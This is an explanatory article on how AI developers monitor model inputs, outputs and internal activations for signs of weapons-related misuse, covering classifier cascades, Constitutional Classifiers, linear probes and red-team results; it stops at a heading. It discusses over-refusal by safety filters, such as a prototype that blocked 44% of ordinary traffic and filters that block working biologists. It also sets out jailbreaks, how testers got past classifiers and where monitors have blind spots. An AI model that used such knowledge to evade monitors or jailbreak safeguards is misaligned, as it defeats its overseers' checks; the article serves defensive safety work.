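# Monitoring AI model inputs and outputs for signs of catastrophic misuse

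## What is monitored and how a request passes through the checks

Companies that host large AI models for others can see the models' traffic, which includes users' prompts, the model's answers, and its calls to outside tools such as a web browser. Monitoring for catastrophic misuse means checking this traffic for signs that someone is deliberately using the model to try to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. The usual concerns are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks on critical systems.

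The scope of monitoring is deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, covers only severe, large-scale scenarios such as the creation and deployment of a bioweapon. Scams and most ordinary crime fall outside the scope, as do most isolated facts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its measures are not meant to withhold single pieces of commonly available information, though they often do.

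Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists and concluded that people with only basic technical training would need a great deal of help to carry out an attack. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts it at dozens of queries over weeks if not months. OpenAI came to much the same view. A project that long would give defenders many chances to notice it, but the developers are assuming that an attack would take that long. Anthropic concedes that someone might get a usable plan from a short session and carry it out without further help, and that its protection against that case is weaker.

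The older defence is to train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. It fails against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 period, notes that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all forbidden questions, because an attacker who has one can use it repeatedly.

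Refusals have improved since, but models still answer some requests they should refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of the time on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests are hard by design, so they are a poor guide to how often refusals fail with ordinary users. They are more relevant to a person who wants a weapon, who can try again after every refusal.

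A second layer of safeguards therefore sits outside the model. This layer is also quick to update. Anthropic can often adjust its filters against a new jailbreak within one to ten days, without major changes to the rest of the system. The Frontier Model Forum argues for stacking safeguards because they should fail independently of each other. That independence is uncertain, since many of the filters are themselves language models and may share some of the main model's blind spots.

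### One request, step by step

The basic tool is the classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of traffic is to contain forbidden content. It might give a bread recipe 0.01 and weapon instructions 0.97. Developers train it on examples labeled according to a written policy.

OpenAI has described how it monitors ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 product that browses the web and runs code for users. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model analyzes the content before classifying it. A question about tax returns would skip this second check, but a question about how manufacturers make a flu vaccine from a weakened virus would go through it.

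That monitor sorts the assistant's output into OpenAI's classes of biological content. Weaponization covers help that has no likely legitimate use. High-risk dual use (useful for both legitimate and harmful ends) covers real practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, even when the purpose is a vaccine. General scientific explanation counts as low risk, so an overview of vaccine production passes, though a detailed working protocol might not.

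In what engineers call a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens all traffic, and a second check that uses more examines whatever the first one flags. The weakness is that anything the first check misses never reaches the second. OpenAI runs the cascade on all of the agent's traffic, checking the user's message, the calls to outside tools and the final answer in each turn. The tool calls matter because an agent can fetch dangerous material instead of writing it.

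Once a prompt passes the initial checks, the model starts to respond, though it may still refuse. The provider may also monitor the model's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier that analyzes this activity instead of the text. OpenAI added classifiers of this type with GPT-5.6. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, a warning from these classifiers pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume.

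Anthropic's classifiers likewise read both inputs and outputs in real time and can block the model from producing the harmful part of a response. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT agent could briefly show disallowed material in a summary of its reasoning or in the log of its actions, even if the system then blocked the final answer. The company thought this material was unlikely to be detailed enough to be dangerous.

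Some halts affect legitimate users. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks would at times slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions for customers with a real need. Anthropic vets organisations by hand and exempts some from certain classifier actions, but continues to monitor them. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI planned to give vetted life scientists detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking weaponization.

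In offline monitoring, the provider analyses stored traffic after users have received their answers, as far as its privacy and retention rules allow. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, the provider can use larger, slower classifiers, which Anthropic says can outperform the real-time ones. This is too late to stop those answers, but the provider can find out how often the live checks fail, how often they block harmless work, and which jailbreaks people are using.

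Human reviewers back up the automated checks. OpenAI has biological-threat experts look at suspicious conversations, bans accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. It tested this process on two days of traffic from red-teamers, people it had asked to attack the system. Every active red-teamer ended up in the high-risk queue, and staff banned them all. This is some evidence that the steps from flagging to banning work, but much weaker evidence that they would catch one careful person among millions of users, because red-teamers send dangerous requests constantly.

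### The numbers that describe a classifier

Someone picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any exchange that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags an exchange that scores 0.83 but not one that scores 0.79.

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a service handles 100,000 exchanges in one day, of which 100 are truly harmful.

- The base rate is how common harmful traffic is among all traffic: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.
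- Recall is the share of truly harmful traffic that the classifier flags. If it catches 90 of the 100, recall is 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags. If it flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless exchanges, the rate is 1%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are truly harmful. Here that is 90 out of 1,089, about 8%.

A classifier can therefore score very well on two of these measures and still be wrong in eleven out of twelve flags, only because harmful traffic is rare.

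OpenAI reports that for ChatGPT agent, it set the biology classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. On test data meant to resemble live traffic, the classifier reached 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. A flag counted as correct if the content was about biology, whether or not it was dangerous. The reasoning monitor, which has the harder task of identifying dangerous biology content, reached 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision. OpenAI says it favoured recall and accepted that it would block some safe uses.

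The monitor's 64.7% precision, the share of its flags that were correct, could be very different in daily operation than on OpenAI's test set. OpenAI built that set from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and from borderline cases, so harmful examples were probably far more common in it than in live traffic, and precision depends on how common they are. The published figures are not enough to determine the monitor's precision in daily operation.

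### Known dangers and unusual behaviour

The term "anomaly detection" is used in two senses. Loosely, it covers any system that picks suspicious items out of a stream, including classifiers that recognise known kinds of dangerous content, which work only after someone has described the danger. Strictly, it means flagging activity that departs from normal traffic, without a description of the harm sought. For example, a system could flag an account whose pattern of use resembles no other account's, whatever its owner was asking about.

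Deployed systems, as their makers describe them, mostly recognise known dangers. OpenAI's monitor sorts content into a taxonomy that the company drew up with experts. Anthropic's classifiers learn from a written list of prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses. The Frontier Model Forum also lists monitoring users' behaviour over time, for instance for repeated probing on a sensitive topic. This comes closer to the strict sense, but it too tends to start from somebody's idea of suspicious behaviour. It is also less established. The Forum found monitoring of inputs and outputs in the safety frameworks of all its member firms, but monitoring of behaviour over time in only some of them.

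When Anthropic switched on its new classifiers in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons. Only the company's older safeguards applied to requests about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From precaution to normal practice

Filters on prompts and answers predate these systems. Clifford's overview already describes them, along with warnings and bans for users who kept triggering them. In 2025, two leading developers began to make real-time monitoring for weapons-related misuse part of their case for releasing a model at all.

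Anthropic acted first, under a safety policy that ties stronger protections to capability thresholds. The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons, and it triggers a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, and it wanted practice in running the protections before they became necessary.

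Anthropic's best evidence came from a public challenge on an earlier set of classifiers, built to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers it put into production might well be easier to beat, because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms.

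OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully guide a novice to severe biological harm. OpenAI turned on the full set of safeguards anyway. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), using inside information that an attacker would not have, found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them.

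OpenAI also tested whether the product helped beginners when its safeguards were in place. People without a biology background took two written quizzes on making biological agents, with or without the product's help. Average scores were 50.5% with help and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% and 37.8% respectively on the other. The trial had the statistical power to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

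Outside reaction was mostly warm. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, Teran held up the release as a model for other developers and asked how quickly OpenAI would detect and stop a malicious user in practice. According to the Forum's brief, every member firm had input and output monitoring in its safety framework by the end of that month, though a framework is a commitment and doesn't show how well the monitoring works.

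In 2026 the same approach spread to cyberattacks. OpenAI deployed its first model with a "High" cybersecurity rating in February, and in September it put Astra in the top category, "Critical". OpenAI lists the familiar layers for Astra: refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection.

### Models that nobody can monitor

Every check described so far runs on the provider's computers. This works for closed-weight models, because the developer keeps the parameters private and controls the interface through which people use the model. But anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and whoever runs it decides which filters to use, if any. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own service, but a user who dislikes being monitored can run the same model elsewhere.

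Capable models of this kind already exist. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyber exploits on its own. They judged that Zhipu had released it without meaningful safeguards, and in their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated the protections it had between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so their comparison of the model with Claude calls for some caution. There is little doubt about the model's strength, though. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on a cybersecurity index.

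How long hosted models stay ahead depends on how the lead is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general capability index and finds the date a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. By this method, on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The actual lag could be longer, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

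Open-weight models appear to lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity than in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average general lag of four months as of May 2026 and a cyber lag of six to seven months as of October 16. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cyber lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. None of these figures measures biological capability separately, and the lag there might be different.

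Monitoring therefore delays misuse. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its brief that safeguards on proprietary models may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without any, and it looks to measures outside the AI industry in that case. If Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closely monitored model in December 2026 will be available in a freely downloadable model by about the middle of 2027.

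## From a written policy to a trained classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and there are presumably very few real examples of catastrophic misuse. In 2025 Anthropic published a way to work around this shortage, called Constitutional Classifiers. Staff write rules, a language model writes examples that fit them, and the company trains two classifiers on those examples, one for prompts and one for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Anthropic was still using the method in the summer of 2026, when it retrained the biology filter on one of its strongest models (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

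### The rules

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list in ordinary English what to block and what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, gives the example that the classifier should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas.

For chemical weapons, the list of blocked content covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. It also covers evading export controls and suppliers' checks on orders. The list of allowed content is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, cleaning products and fireworks, as well as gardening advice and how to make a sandwich.

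The allowed list also includes things like making a fake ID and hacking a power grid. These count as harmless because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Other safeguards have to deal with the rest, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each for a specific type of harm. A low score from one classifier therefore means only that the text is probably not about that classifier's subject.

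Sharma and colleagues found that adding training examples based on the allowed list improved robustness by over 40%, compared with using only a fixed pool of ordinary text for the harmless examples. The likely reason is that engineers choose the threshold to keep false alarms under a limit. If the classifier gives high scores to school chemistry, they have to raise the threshold, and more harmful content then falls below it.

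### Writing the examples

To turn the rules into training data, the team used a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This model wrote prompts for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removed any refusals.

An ordinary model would be a poor choice for this job. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which presents open-source software for generating such data, warns that if a model is told only to write "unsafe" examples, they will reflect its own safety training regardless of the target policy. Sharma and colleagues ran into a similar problem when choosing a model to turn into a classifier. A model with only its initial training worked better than one that had also been trained to refuse, probably because the second had already learned a different definition of harm. For instance,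 it might treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

Next the team used software to make many variants of each example. The software translated the examples into other languages, reworded them, changed the standing instructions that came before them, and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Each variant kept the original's label because its meaning was the same. In general, the classifiers improved as the team used more kinds of rewriting.

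The team also had a model invent new attacks, with mixed results. Many of them got the target model to answer, but the answer had little to do with the original question, and training on these attacks made the classifiers worse. The team learned to filter them out. In a later version, the team left out invented attacks altogether because the harmless questions meant to balance them were too close to the forbidden categories and confused the classifier.

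Finally, the team added harmless prompts and answers to limit false alarms. Contractors supplied this material, so the company did not have to train on its users' conversations.

Both classifiers are language models. The prompt classifier receives the user's text in a template that ends in an unfinished sentence, and its completion of that sentence labels the text harmful or not. The answer classifier has an extra component that outputs a number. Sentence completion was more accurate for both classifiers, but a number is easier to produce while an answer is still being written, so the team accepted a somewhat weaker answer classifier. The prompt classifier partly compensates by also learning to block prompts that would make the answer unreadable to the answer classifier.

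### Stopping an answer partway

Chatbots display an answer as they generate it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A check that waited for the complete answer would either delay the display or come after the user had seen the text. The answer classifier therefore uses streaming prediction. After every token, it gives a new score that estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given only the text so far.

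Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the first seven tokens of an answer get these invented scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Highest so far | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The score passes 0.60 at the seventh token, and the system stops the answer there. The dip at the fourth token makes no difference. A single score above 0.60 ends an answer, even if the next sentence would have shown that the answer was harmless.

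In training, each answer has one label, harmful or harmless. At each token, the further the classifier's score is from that label, the larger the penalty. For a harmful answer the penalty is the negative logarithm of the score, so it would be about 3.2 for the 0.04 at the second token and only about 0.34 for the 0.71 at the seventh. This pushes the classifier to raise its score on harmful answers as early as it can. Harmful and harmless answers often begin alike, so early on the best it can do is estimate what share of answers with that opening turn out to be harmful.

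The highest score so far is what matters in use, but training on that alone is unstable because only the highest-scoring token gets any feedback. Sharma and colleagues therefore train on (1 − ω) × the current score + ω × the highest so far, where the weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A classifier can correctly flag an answer but stop it only after the user has seen harmful text. To measure how often this happens, the team took 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For each answer that the answer classifier caught, they kept only the text that would have appeared before the classifier stopped it. A language model acting as judge rated this visible text as harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

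The software around the classifier can also fail. During human testing, one report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised a flag.

### How the first versions performed

For the human testing, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to jailbreak a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testing took 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate.

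To grade an answer, the team compared it with a list of details that a model without safeguards tends to give. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Many of the highest scores came from exploiting the grading, so they probably overstate how much useful help the attackers got.

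This was a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The team later built a version on a smaller model that cut the false-positive rate to about 1.74% and did even better against a sample of the recorded attacks. But those attacks were aimed at the prototype, and people free to probe the new version might have found different weaknesses.

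The best-known figures come from another set of classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers (about 19 conversations), a difference that was not statistically significant.

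The classifiers block chemists more often than that average suggests. Sharma and colleagues tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection. The model alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26% of a set of very hard but harmless chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes probably happen partly because small models can't follow advanced chemistry.

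The classifiers also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of computation. The team based this estimate on what Anthropic charges for each model and on the average length of real traffic, about 19,300 tokens per prompt and 600 per answer. Since both classifiers were the same size, nearly all the extra cost must have come from reading the prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient successor.

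### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened the chemical weapons system to the public for a week. Of the 13,960 participants, four got past all eight questions.

No participant succeeded in the first five days, and four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. It estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. After answering seven questions, each still needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth.

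The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether their answers were good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in practice it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers contained less of the expected detail, on average, than answers from an unguarded model. But participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so the contest's design may explain the missing detail as much as the classifiers do.

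Before the challenge was over, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* that he was disappointed by Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Anthropic says that the protections it deployed three months later also do not aim to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal.

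Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model that helps show when this matters. Suppose a project has many steps and fails if any step fails. A novice with an unrestricted model completes each step 95% of the time. Someone as successful as the best red-teamer gets a full answer for 60% of the steps and a partial answer for the other 40%, and a partial answer gives them a 50% chance of completing the step. Their chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

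For a 50-step project, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about two in a million, but for a five-step project it falls only from 77% to 27%. If the model is roughly right, partial jailbreaks are close to useless for a long project but quite useful for a short one, or for someone who already knows how to do most of the steps. The model probably exaggerates the protection in both cases, since it assumes nobody can recover from a failed step by asking again. The team presents it only as an illustration.

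### Changing the policy

The main advantage of synthetic data is that it lets a provider cover a new danger quickly. The provider adds a category to the constitution, generates examples and retrains the classifier, without waiting for real attacks or collecting anyone's conversations. The chemical weapons classifiers were made with a new constitution and much the same procedure.

The same process can narrow a filter that blocks too much. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. It gives no comparable figure for missed threats,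 but says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so working biologists gained much less than patients and students.

A provider can also respond to a newly discovered jailbreak by having a model write many variations of it and retraining the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming programme. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so a provider that patches often should re-test on harmless traffic each time.

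Some developers want to avoid retraining altogether. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to apply whatever rules accompany the text, so a policy change takes effect as soon as someone edits them. Sharma and colleagues tested a simpler form of this idea by giving a large general-purpose model written instructions and up to 32 worked examples. It was less robust than their trained classifiers, refused more and cost more to run. That model had no special training in following policies, so the result doesn't settle whether YuFeng-XGuard's approach can compete.

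### What the examples leave out

Machine-written examples tend to be tidier than real conversations. *BARRED* (2026), which proposes another way to train such filters, notes that these examples often lack variety or have incorrect labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available prompt classifier from the company Astroware AI, also warns that a classifier may learn the quirks of machine-written text instead of the policy.

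HaloGuard tried to prevent this by modelling the style of its synthetic prompts on real ones. It also generated pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, such as a question about committing arson and one about investigating it. Nearly two-thirds of its 1.26 million examples are harmless, and most of those are deliberately close to the line between harmless and harmful.

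Anthropic found that a nuclear weapons classifier it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration performed differently on synthetic and real text. They tested it on several hundred synthetic prompts, because the agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' data. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. On live traffic, it began to flag harmless conversations about nuclear weapons in the news after events in the Middle East. Anthropic concluded that such grey areas are hard to capture in synthetic data. It still judged that the classifier worked well in practice. A further step reviewed flagged conversations as a group and identified the ones about news as harmless.

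Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that the nuclear classifier was needed, arguing that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, the classifier has nothing to protect. That may be right for nuclear weapons, where governments keep the most important details classified. The argument is weaker in biology, where Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex tasks.

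A harder problem is that the classifier inherits any gaps in the policy. If a constitution omits a route to a weapon, the generator will write few or no examples of it, and tests drawn from the same constitution will not reveal the omission. A more detailed policy helps, such as HaloGuard's with its 2,940 subcategories, but someone still has to think of each subcategory. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against approaches to CBRN weapons that it has not focused on.

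Tests written by other people give some idea of how much a classifier covers. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran its biology classifiers on two outside sets of questions related to dangerous biology. They blocked 64.6% of one set and 72.3% of the other. These figures are hard to interpret because both sets exclude the most hazardous material, and Anthropic did not expect or want to block everything. The classifiers blocked 100% of the questions from Anthropic's own trial, in which people planned an attack of the kind the company was worried about.

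## Choosing what the monitor reads and what it costs

Even a well-trained classifier can assess only the material it receives, which can be the prompt, the answer or both. Other monitors use the main model's internal activity, or prompt the main model to assess the conversation. These options differ in how early they can stop a harmful answer and how much computation they add.

| What the monitor reads | When it can act | Extra computation |
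|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Before the answer begins | A second model reads every prompt |
| Answer alone | While the main model is writing | A second model reads every answer |
| Prompt and answer together | Before the answer begins and while the main model is writing | A second model reads everything |
| Internal activity | Before the answer begins and while the main model is writing | Almost none |
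| The main model's own assessment | After the answer | A short instruction and a few words of output |

A monitor that reads only prompts can act before the user has seen anything, but it has no access to the main model's response, so it will flag a dangerous request even if the model was about to refuse. A monitor that reads only answers has what the user received, but may lack the context to interpret it. For example, nobody can judge the answer "the second one, but use twice as much" without the question.

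### Prompt and answer together

Sharma and colleagues built the first Constitutional Classifiers with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get harmful material past this pair because the harm was apparent only from reading the prompt and answer together.

These attacks also made the main model less capable. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. That gives some protection, since a less capable model gives worse advice on weapons. But the large gap between the two results worried the team, because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

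The team's solution, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses an exchange classifier, which reads an answer together with the prompt that produced it. The classifier first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the main model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens using everything before it as context. It stores its earlier calculations, so it does not have to reprocess the prompt each time. The team did not need a new training method, because its ordinary prompt classifier worked well when it also received the answer.

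To compare the two designs, Anthropic had red-teamers try to get detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier.

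Per query, that is about half as many. But at the old rate, the red-teamers would have found about four in that many queries, and a drop from four to two could easily be luck. The hours that attackers reported also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

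However, the exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the pair it replaced, because a larger model had to read both the prompts and the answers. In the old pair, a small model had read the answers.

### A cheap check first

The team cut this cost with a cascade. A classifier about a third of the size of the main one screened all traffic and sent whatever looked suspicious on for further checking. This first classifier never refuses anything by itself, so engineers can set its threshold low and tolerate many false alarms.

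The small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the large one, which uses three times as much computation per exchange. If the small classifier uses one unit per exchange, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.3 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone, though updating the large classifier to a newer model would by itself have reduced computation threefold.

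Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. No attack from Anthropic's paid bounty programme got detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

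OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent is also a cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that its first classifier detects a topic, biology, while theirs is meant to detect jailbreak attempts. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, which helps to explain why OpenAI's first classifier had higher recall than the reasoning model that runs after it.

A biology topic filter also sends every student's homework question about cells to the slower model. This is practical if biology makes up a small share of the traffic. A topic filter would probably work less well for cyberattacks, because one that caught anything related to software security would also send the slower model a lot of ordinary programming.

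### How a probe works

Since the first check used most of the cascade's compute, the next step was to replace it with one that used less. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model already computes these to write its answer, so a monitor can use them without computing them again.

A linear probe turns the activations into a score. It multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. It then passes the total, z, through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

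Suppose a probe reads only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, 0.8 and −0.4 and a constant of −1.0. The weighted sum is 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.2, or 2.0. Adding the constant gives 1.0, and the sigmoid turns that into a score of about 0.73. A real probe does the same with far more numbers. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

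The weights come from training on labelled exchanges. One problem was that a single odd token could raise the score enough to cut off a harmless answer. The team therefore averaged the weighted sums over 16 tokens in training and used a running average in operation, so that only a sustained signal raises a flag.

The other problem, which had also affected the first answer classifier, was that when harmful and harmless answers begin alike, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards the middle. The team gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe can then give the harmless opening of a harmful answer a low score without much penalty, and raise the score when the harmful part arrives. A confident mistake on a harmless answer still carries a heavy penalty, which makes sense when one flag is enough to stop an answer.

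The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. It set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small classifier in the cascade and almost as few as the large one. Probes that used fewer of the model's layers did worse. The attacks were old, though, and nobody had designed them to get past a probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

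The probe was most useful when combined with a separate classifier. Their mistakes tended to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, and averaging their outputs let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The team chose the best mix using the same data it reported results on, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is, but an equal mix did nearly as well.

### The finished system

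In the final version, a probe monitors all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate exchange classifier. For those, the system combines the two results before the sigmoid step, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

Anthropic ran this system for a month on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, recording what it would have blocked. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the earlier designs as follows, with computation given relative to the separate classifiers.

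| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is by far the clearest gain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published version.

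Most of the improvement in refusals came before the final system. Anthropic compares that system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with the 0.38% in its first publication, but an updated version of the old design had already reduced the rate to 0.073%. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system's robustness. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. One success in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence about whether this system is safer than the cascade before it. There is better evidence for exchange classifiers in general, since the three systems that used them had a total of eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. This comparison is still rough, because the team changed the questions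 and the rewards between rounds.

The cost figures for probes don't include retraining. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a provider has to train a new probe for each new model, whereas a separate classifier can monitor any model. Using a probe also requires access to the activations, which most business customers who reach a model over the internet don't have.

A probe's score also comes without a reason, so it is hard for a human reviewer to check. Some newer tools instead translate a model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that this translation is proving workable and that Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on it, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

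### Long prompts

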